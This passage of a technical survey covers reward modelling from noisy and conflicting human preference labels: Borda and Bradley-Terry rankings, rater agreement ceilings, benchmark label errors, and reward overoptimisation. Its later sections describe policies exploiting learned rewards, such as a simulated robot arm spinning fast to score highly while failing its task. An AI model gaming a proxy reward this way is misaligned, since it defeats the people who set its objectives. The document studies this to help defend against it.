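Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the case of the two groups. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was told to apply, the day of the week or random noise. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

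With mixed raters, a Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, in which response z has probability s(z). Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, with a response counting as half a win against itself. The Borda score of y is its win rate against a randomly drawn response:

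Borda(y) = Σ s(z) · P(y, z).

The proof uses the slope of the logistic loss, which for a single pair is again F(d) minus the win rate, where d is the fitted gap. If each response y has its own score r(y), which the fit can adjust freely, the slopes from all of y's comparisons must cancel out where the loss is lowest. This gives

Σ s(z) · F(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result when all responses are equally common. Halpern and colleagues give this proof for any sampling distribution and trace the equation back to Zermelo.

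Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda order can differ from both the majority's order and the order of average utility. In their example, 60% of raters value response P at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response Q is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom value P at 0. Everyone values response R at 2. P has the highest average utility, 6.0 compared with 2.8 for Q and 2.0 for R, and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But Q beats R in 90% of comparisons, which puts Q first in the Borda order if the three responses are equally common.

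The order also depends on which pairs the developer shows to raters. In the table, R appears at different frequencies, while P and Q are equally common.

| Share of R among sampled responses | Borda score of P | Borda score of Q | Borda score of R | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.300 | P |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.333 | Q |
| 1/2 | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.375 | Q |

P comes first only if R makes up less than a quarter of the sample. A language model that often produces paraphrases of R could therefore move Q ahead of P without any rater changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. To use it, the developer has to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

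None of this happens if the hidden context is independent noise with the same distribution for every response. A better response then wins at least as often as a worse one against every opponent, and it beats the worse one more than half the time, so its Borda score is higher under any sampling distribution. If the ranking from a flexible reward model trained on plenty of data changes when the developer reweights the sampled responses, the noise assumption is probably wrong.

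Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda score ignores how strongly raters prefer one response to another. When all responses are equally common, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings. A rater who finds P slightly better than Q and R therefore counts as much as one who finds it vastly better. They point out that this can be an advantage, since giving extra weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that raters may gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule. For example, a rater who wants P to win could rank its closest rival last.

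### How much can mixed labels reveal about average utility?

When raters want different things, no method can always tell from their comparisons which option has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an option worth 0 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. Each option wins half the comparisons, and the second has the higher average utility, 1. If the second option were worth 1 and −3 instead, each would still win half the comparisons, but the second option's average would be −1, lower than the first's.

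Halpern and colleagues extend the result to raters who are themselves noisy. Average utility remains unidentifiable unless the link function F is a straight line, but noise within each rater can still make the majority favour the response with the higher average. In the two-group example, 60% of raters prefer B by 1 and 40% prefer A by 2, so A has the higher average utility but wins only 40% of comparisons without noise. If each rater also has unit logistic noise, A wins 0.6 × 26.9% + 0.4 × 88.1% = 51.4%. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when the noise is large compared with the gaps, the win rate depends mostly on the average gap.

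A worst-case bound shows the same pattern. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the noise is logistic with scale 1/β, and each rater makes one comparison. Echenique and colleagues cite a result that, for any method of choosing a response, there are populations for which the best response has an average utility higher than the chosen one's by a factor of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

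The bound is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.0 for β = 10, so the possible loss of utility is much larger when raters are nearly deterministic. For large β, Halpern and colleagues report that picking the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score can do at least twice as badly as this bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against any other policy's, matches the bound.

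### Objections from voting theory

Voting theorists also judge a rule by the principles, or axioms, that it satisfies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward learning against two axioms in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the learned ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to learn the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it.

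The Borda rule satisfies Pareto optimality, but it fails majority consistency in the example with P, Q and R. When the reward must be a linear function of the responses' features, Bradley-Terry fails both. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove this for a broad family of convex losses, even when every rater's utility is linear and the learner sees every rater's full ranking.

A smaller version of their construction has four responses with two features each: K = (2, 1), L = (1, 1), M = (0, 0) and M′ = (−0.01, 0.005). For 60% of raters the feature weights are (1, 4), which gives the ranking K, L, M′, M. For the other 40% they are (−1, 0), which gives M′, M, L, K. Every rater prefers M′ to M, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equally many comparisons of each pair gives weights of about (0.19, 0.13), which score M′ 0.001 below M. Predicting the comparisons involving K and L requires a positive weight on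 the first feature, and the features of M and M′ differ too little for the raters' agreement on that pair to change this.

This is the same kind of trade-off as in the earlier example with accuracy and detail, except that here a linear function would fit each group perfectly. The axiom violation is serious because even unanimous agreement did not determine the order, but the utility loss is small because no rater thinks M′ is better than M by more than 0.01.

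Ge, Halpern and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority vote, and adds Pareto optimality as a constraint. They also prove that an addition like this is necessary, because any linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can violate a unanimous preference.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

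Siththaranjan and colleagues respond to hidden context by having the reward model predict a distribution of utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the first response wins with probability

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

One version is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for each response's utility and no correlation between responses' utilities. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utility values.

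They tested both on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. So that the prompt would not reveal the criterion, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then checked which response each reward model ranked higher in 187 pairs. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

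| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value distribution, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the bottom of the predicted distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. Predicting the distribution did not help by itself. The same ranking rule would probably make the outcome worse in the college admissions example. Information about the Pell Grant divides raters, so a rule that avoids divisive answers would leave it out even more often.

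The distributions were more useful for detecting hidden context. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the response explained 89% of the variance in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

Neither version solves the problem of skewed noise. In the Gaussian model, the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the comparisons, so for the responses A and B from the start of this section, the model has to give B the higher mean. The ten-value version can represent A's skewed distribution, but we cannot tell from labels on this pair how far A's upper value is above B.

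Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that win rates in the Gaussian model, as in any random utility model, do not determine the scale or origin of the utilities. With few responses, there are further ambiguities. For example, three responses give only three win rates, but four unknown quantities remain after we fix the scale and origin.

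Their solution is to ask two questions about each response on its own: whether its utility exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the shares of positive answers, converted to standard normal units. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of judgements of a response exceed 0 and 16% exceed 2, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so raters disagree more about this response. The formula assumes that the judgements follow a Gaussian distribution. For A, with thresholds of 0.5 and 2, the same 40% of judgements exceed both thresholds, so none fall between them, and no Gaussian distribution can match that.

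Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets in which raters often disagree. However, the threshold labels in these experiments recorded whether a single score for each response passed the thresholds. That score came from another reward model or from a judge's ratings of several qualities, not from asking many people about the response. Such labels can set the scale of the rewards, but they contain little direct information about how much people disagree.

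### Is disagreement an error or a conflict?

Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as error around a shared truth. This assumption is natural for many questions, such as whether a program runs or when a historical event happened, because two raters who disagree cannot both be right. On this view, better instructions, more expert raters and more labels should bring the learned ranking closer to the true one, and a reward model that preserved the disagreement would preserve mistakes. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that methods built on this assumption have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

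Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue that people can legitimately disagree about how an AI system should behave because they have different values or priorities. Raters may disagree about when a chatbot should refuse a request, or how blunt it should be, without any of them making a mistake. Collecting more labels then only gives a more precise estimate of how the raters are split. The developer still has to choose a rule for combining their preferences, and there is no true ranking to learn until the developer does so.

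No rule is an obvious default. In the two-group example, A has a higher average utility than B because the minority cares more, but this comparison assumes that one unit of utility means the same for every rater. If we rescale each rater's utilities so that their favourite response is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6. Response times don't settle this either, because using them to compare raters assumes that equally fast answers reflect equally strong preferences. The Borda rule avoids comparing how strongly raters feel, and it tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland compromises over distinctive answers.

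Real datasets surely contain both error and conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe both as hidden context, which is convenient for proofs, but developers need to tell them apart to decide what to do. Repeated labels from the same rater would help separate them. Most of the disagreement is probably noise if raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, and it is conflict if they are individually consistent but differ from each other. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons per rater can identify the mixture of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about its structure.

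### Do raters have stable utilities?

Both accounts of disagreement assume there is a fixed utility to learn, either one that raters share or one for each rater. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions this with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty participants, recruited online, each compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices on a separate page. In four of each participant's trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice. They could no longer see the two responses side by side.

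The 50 participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them noticed none. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. But some justifications still matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task.

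Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the context of the question shapes those preferences. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tests whether people remember and recognise their choice, not whether they would make it again. The result is also compatible with a random utility model. If two responses are nearly tied, a rater may have little reason to remember which one they picked, and can easily find something good to say about either. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also measured how strongly participants preferred their original choice, or asked them to compare the same pairs again.

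The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Independent labels with a flip probability of 32.5% on every pair would produce this agreement rate. That probability is close to the 33.6% in the simulated labels of Aouad and colleagues. Raters with stable but different values could produce the same agreement rate.

Earlier studies that Wu cites challenge stable utilities more directly. When experimenters swapped people's choices between faces, the false choices influenced their later choices, and reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. In a random utility model, a mistaken label leaves the true utility unchanged. But if believing they chose an option makes raters like it more, labelling changes the utilities it is supposed to measure. Repeated labels from the same rater would then look more consistent than the rater's original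 preferences were.

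## How can a reward model be tested when the test labels are noisy?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data and report the share of labels it predicts correctly. These test labels are typically as noisy as the training labels, so this accuracy measures how often the model matches noisy labels rather than whether it ranks the responses correctly.

Even a perfect ranker would score below 100%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. Its expected score is the

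accuracy ceiling = 1 − average flip probability.

For the responses A, B and C, the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels is 66.9%. A reward model that scores 65% on these labels may therefore be close to the best possible, whereas the same score on noise-free labels would mean that it misranks more than a third of the pairs.

Researchers can measure the ceiling directly only if they know the true utilities. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close. People compared stretches of an agent's behaviour whose rewards the researchers knew, and the researchers encouraged them to judge by a particular quantity. When the quantity was total reward, a noise-free rule that always followed total reward matched 75.3% of the labels. When it was regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best decisions, a rule based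 on regret matched 75.8%. The mismatched labels, about a quarter in each case, include random mistakes but also judgements by people who were using some other criterion.

### Rater agreement is not the ceiling

It is tempting to use the agreement rate between two raters as the ceiling. But two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent and each label has flip probability p,

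agreement = (1 − p)² + p².

If p is the same on every pair, we can solve this for the flip probability:

p = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1))/2.

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's widely used dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu cites a 63% agreement rate between the researchers and the annotators who labelled it. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, this rate implies that 24.5% of labels are flipped, so a perfect ranker would match 75.5% of them. The researchers and annotators agree less often than that because both make mistakes.

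If the flip probability p varies between pairs, the agreement rate determines only a range for the ceiling, because it fixes the average of (1 − 2p)² while the ceiling depends on the average of 1 − 2p. With 63% agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 63% to 75.5%. It is 63% if 26% of the pairs are completely clear and the rest are coin flips. For A, B and C, two raters would agree 57.8% of the time, and the constant-flip formula would give a ceiling of 69.7%, although the actual ceiling is 66.9%.

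A reward model can therefore match the labels more often than people agree with each other. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on HH-RLHF with DPO, and the model's implied rewards matched 68.45% of the test labels. If the random utility model holds, this result also raises the lower bound on the ceiling to about 68%.

These calculations assume that both raters are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the ceiling for the annotators' labels would be 63%. If both raters favour long responses, they will agree more often without being right more often, and a reward model that learns this bias can score higher than a perfect ranker.

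### Correcting for a constant flip rate

Suppose the flip probability is p on every pair, and a reward model ranks a share R of the pairs correctly. It matches a label if it ranks the pair correctly and the label is right, or if it misranks the pair and the label is wrong. So

measured accuracy = R(1 − p) + (1 − R)p,

and solving for R gives the usual correction:

R = (measured accuracy − p)/(1 − 2p).

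If a reward model ranks R = 90% of the pairs correctly and p = 25% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and the correction gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.50 = 90%. A second reward model that ranks 80% of the pairs correctly would score 65%. The noise halves the difference between the two models, from 10 percentage points to 5, so it takes about four times as many test pairs to show which is better.

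The correction fails when flips concentrate on near ties. In the earlier example with uniformly spread gaps, a function that misranked every pair with a gap below 0.2 had a ranking error of 20% and a label accuracy of 61.0%. The average flip probability was 38.0%, so the correction gives

(0.610 − 0.380)/(1 − 0.760) = 96%,

although the true ranking accuracy is 80%. The correction assumes that each mistake lowers label accuracy by the average amount, but mistakes on near ties lower it by much less. For a function that misranks a random fifth of the pairs, the correction gives the right answer, 80%. For one that misranks the fifth with the widest gaps, it gives 65%.

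The 96% is still informative about utility. A function that misranked a random 4% of the pairs would keep about 92% of a perfect ranking's benefit over choosing by coin flip, and the function that misranks the near ties keeps about the same share.

A developer who knows roughly how wide the gaps are can apply the correction separately to groups of pairs with similar gaps. In the example, measured accuracy is 47.5% on gaps below 0.2 and 64.4% on the rest. The average flip probabilities in the two groups are 47.5% and 35.6%, so the corrected accuracies are 0% and 100%. Weighting these by group size gives the correct overall accuracy of 80%.

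This correction needs a lot of data. With 1,000 labels on the narrow gaps, measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.05, which increases the standard error to 32 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 40,000 labels, even if the developer already knows the flip probability.

### How noisy are human preference labels?

Asking the same person twice is the most direct way to measure noise within a rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that widely used preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had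 called "slightly better". We would expect this pattern if people are more likely to change their choice when two responses are nearly tied, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement between different people varies more. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. The table converts three of these agreement rates into ceilings, assuming independent errors and equally noisy labels.

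| Labels compared | Agreement | Flip probability, if constant | Possible range of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators | 63% | 24.5% | 63–75.5% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person three days apart | 68% | 20% | 68–80% |
| *TaP*, different human annotators | about 80% | 11% | 80–89% |

Language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The same formula would put their flip probability at about 5%. The true probability is likely higher, because language models learn from similar data and probably share many errors.

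Many datasets instead report Cohen's kappa, which is agreement above the level expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. When each side wins half of the comparisons, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. But kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements, yet kappa was −0.010 because nearly all their judgements were the same single answer. Many preference datasets also use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in ratings more than small ones, so the formula above can't convert it into a flip probability.

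Selecting raters can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset with up to five annotators per sample, of whom the developers kept only the three who agreed most. They also removed annotators they did not trust, and weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Keeping the three most similar of five yes-or-no labels would produce perfect agreement even from coin flips, because at least three of the five must match. The effect is weaker with HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, but some of the rise in kappa must come from the selection itself. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for comparisons derived from the ratings of three to five people in this dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref.

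Removing inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. They see this as evidence that the noise is biased towards leniency. But the link between consistency and higher scores may partly be an effect of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

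Automated audits offer another way to estimate how many labels are wrong. Song and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro look for wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test set by comparing each pair with a similar one. It flagged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. When two other language models repeated the audit, any two of the three agreed on only 60% to 68% of the cases, mainly because some were stricter than others. If every label had the same 18.4% chance of being flipped, raters would agree 70% of the time, but agreement for this dataset is 63%. The difference is probably partly because an auditor can recognise a clear mistake, but a flipped label on a near tie looks like a reasonable choice.

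In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The HH-RLHF figure cannot be a flip probability in a random utility model, because it would cap accuracy on the noisy labels at 61%, well below what Song and colleagues reached. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so Cleanlab probably assessed each response separately. In that case, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled.

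### How benchmarks obtain cleaner labels

Benchmark developers can avoid much of this noise by using questions with checkable answers. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. A program checks whether responses follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, two language models judge each response independently, and the developers keep it only if the two agree. For mathematics, a majority vote selects candidate answers and the developers then check every item by hand.

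One part of RewardBench 2 tests how reward models handle near ties. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and the benchmark does not rank them. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it earns a better result if the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

Even questions with checkable answers can have wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyse, because stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. GPT-5.4, using judgements from several strong models, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates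 imply that about 6.6% of all analysed items have a wrong or debatable label.

The problems are concentrated in a few subsets of the benchmarks. Land and Bikel flagged under 1% of the reasoning items in the original RewardBench, 21% of the instruction-following items in RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hardest chat items in another benchmark, RM-Bench. In those chat items, the response labeled better is concise, and the other is more detailed but has added factual errors. If the errors are minor, the detailed response may be better.

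Mislabelled items lower a perfect ranker's score, because it gets every one of them wrong, and raise the score of a worse model that shares the benchmark's bias. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. It also agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have optimised for them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the data.

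Benchmarks also differ in how they treat near ties. Land and Bikel argue that nearly equivalent pairs can be useful for training, where noise averages out, but make poor test items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests only on pairs labeled "much better", which raises the maximum achievable accuracy but gives little information about how well a reward model ranks closer pairs. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) instead leaves out pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, to keep the test difficult. Its three annotators, all with PhDs, agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The 85% figure is unsuitable for estimating a flip probability, because the annotators' answers were no longer independent. It is better to include both close and clear pairs and report the results separately. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) allows this because it marks which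 pairs have a narrow gap in the scores of its three AI judges.

Reward models can rank differently on clean labels than on human preferences. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has one part with checkable answers. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another part has 16,000 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena. Fang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench and on the human-labelled part of PPE. When they trained a Gaussian reward model on MultiPref, adding threshold labels raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. With one source, however, its accuracy on PPE fell from 57.7% to 56.3%. A constant flip rate would shrink an improvement but could not turn it into a loss, so the two benchmarks probably differ in more than noise,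 either in the kinds of pairs they contain or in their criteria for the better response.

### Testing against a gold reward

In a simulation, the true utilities are known, so a reward model can be tested without noisy labels. Researchers choose a "gold" reward to supply the true utilities, train the model on noisy labels generated from it, and then test the model on new pairs ordered by the gold reward. This measures ranking error directly, and a perfect ranker scores 100%. They can also generate noisy labels for the test pairs to check how well accuracy on those labels predicts ranking accuracy.

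The results depend on how researchers simulate the noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps a fixed share of labels at random, a common procedure that makes near ties no noisier than other pairs. If 33.6% of labels are flipped this way, then by the earlier bound 56 labels are enough to settle any pair with 95% confidence. With Bradley-Terry noise, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs 2,400 labels. The constant-flip correction also works perfectly in a simulation with random swaps, which could be misleading about how well it works on human labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also tests a more realistic version, in which flips are more likely when the reward gap is small.

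The amount of noise matters too. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a true reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reward gap. The paper describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous and calls this a realistic level of disagreement. But the gaps have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise flips only about 2.5% of the labels. Flipping 24.5% of them would require noise about twelve times as large.

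The gold reward is usually a learned model with its own errors. Wu used a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels to judge others trained on deliberately corrupted versions, so any errors in the original labels also affect the test. Fang and colleagues used a public reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the gold reward, but trained their own reward models on human comparisons. A low gold score in their test may therefore mean that UltraRM's scores differ from the human raters' preferences, not that a reward model failed to learn the true ranking from noisy labels. Even when the gold reward generates the training labels, it represents a single rater with fixed preferences, so the test leaves out conflicts between raters and any biases they share.

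However, a gold reward can score responses that nobody has compared, including those of a policy trained on the reward model. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls accuracy on benchmarks like RewardBench "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately want a good policy. Wu found that accuracy can stay almost the same while the responses a reward model selects get worse.

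## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward learned from noisy labels?

Raters usually compare responses from the developer's starting policy. As the developer optimises that policy against the fitted reward model, its responses change, and the reward model has to rank pairs that were rare or absent in its training data. This covariate shift adds to the posterior drift between the noisy labels and the true order.

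Developers optimise in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward model score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy itself. Either way, KL divergence from the starting policy measures how hard the developer has optimised. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives it for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 10, 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

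### Good responses are harder to tell apart

Suppose the true utilities of a prompt's responses follow a standard normal distribution and we draw n responses. A point x on the utility scale lies between the best and the second best if exactly one draw is above x. This has probability nΦ(x)^(n−1)(1 − Φ(x)), and integrating over x gives the expected gap:

expected gap = n ∫ Φ(x)^(n−1) (1 − Φ(x)) dx.

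The table uses expected values of normal order statistics from the University of Washington, with unit logistic noise and the earlier formula for the number of labels.

| Responses drawn | Expected gap between the best two | Chance of a correct label at that gap | Labels for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 75.6% | 23 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 66.1% | 58 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 63.1% | 87 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 60.5% | 135 |

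It takes nearly four times as many labels to tell apart the best two out of ten as to tell apart a random pair. These gaps are averages, and individual gaps vary. Because F flattens as gaps widen, the average share of correct labels is a little lower than the share at the average gap, at 72.5% for n = 2 and about 62% for n = 10.

Optimisation doesn't always narrow the gaps in reward between responses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward). If rewards are standard normal, this moves their mean from 0 to η but leaves their standard deviation at 1, so two random responses from the new policy differ in reward by as much as before, on average. The gaps do narrow if the distribution has a shorter upper tail than lower tail, because the variance then falls as η rises from zero. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses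 to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had this shape, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75.

Misranking two nearly tied responses loses little utility, but errors near the top still matter more than errors elsewhere, because an optimised policy mostly produces high-scoring responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Chasing the Tail* for a reward model whose score depends only on the gold reward. They measure a response's quality by its percentile among the starting policy's responses. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses and ranks the rest correctly, their formula gives the optimised policy a 92% win rate against the starting policy at a KL divergence of 2.0 nats, compared with 95% under a correct reward. At 3.6 nats, the win rates are 91% and 99%. Reversing the worst tenth instead makes almost no difference at either divergence.

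In this example the win rate falls only gradually towards 90%, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as collapsing when the top of the ranking is wrong. Percentiles also don't show the size of the loss, which is small if the best tenth are nearly tied.

### Selection favours overrated responses

Suppose a reward model's scores and the true utilities are both standard normal, with correlation ρ. A response with score s has an expected true utility of ρs. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54, so best-of-10 selection raises true utility by 1.54ρ on average. That gain is 1.54 for a perfect reward model, 0.77 when ρ = 0.5, and zero when ρ = 0. The selected response's score averages 1.54 in all three cases, so a rising score is no evidence that responses are improving.

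Independent errors of equal size therefore shrink the gain but never turn it into a loss. For more optimisation to do harm, errors have to be larger on some responses than on others. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers. If the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂, best-of-n selection first improves accuracy and then reduces it. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

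n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. If we then add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, the two spreads become more alike and n* rises to about 1.7 million.

Noisy labels can produce unequal errors even when the noise is the same for every response. Suppose one response has won its only comparison and another has won 90 out of 100, all against random opponents. The first has the higher win rate, but with standard normal utilities and unit logistic noise, its expected utility is only 0.36, while the second's is above 2. A search over thousands of responses for the highest win rate will find many that won a single comparison by luck.

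### Accurate reward models and failed policies

This kind of failure can occur without label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used labels that always followed a gold reward, which stood in for true preferences. As the optimised policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grew, its gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell. The fall is known as overoptimisation.

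Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found more severe failures in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated varied trajectories by adding random actions to a well-trained policy, then labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. They fitted a reward model to these noise-free labels and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

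| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the new policy reached speeds not found in that data. The learned reward also scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so the failure came from the reward model rather than the policy's training.

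Tien and colleagues then drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model. This changed fewer than 3% of the labels, because most trajectories differed widely in reward. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies did considerably worse. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the model trained on noise-free labels (a distance of 0.136 versus 0.165). On the states the optimised policies visited, however, it was further from the true reward (0.164 versus 0.130).

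These distances are averages over three training runs, and in one of the four settings measured, the divergence was smaller with noisy labels. The 52,326 pairs came from only 324 trajectories, so the dataset had little variety. The results suggest that a small amount of noise can affect which reward function a model learns when several fit the training pairs well. Which one it learns has little effect until optimisation moves the policy away from the training data.

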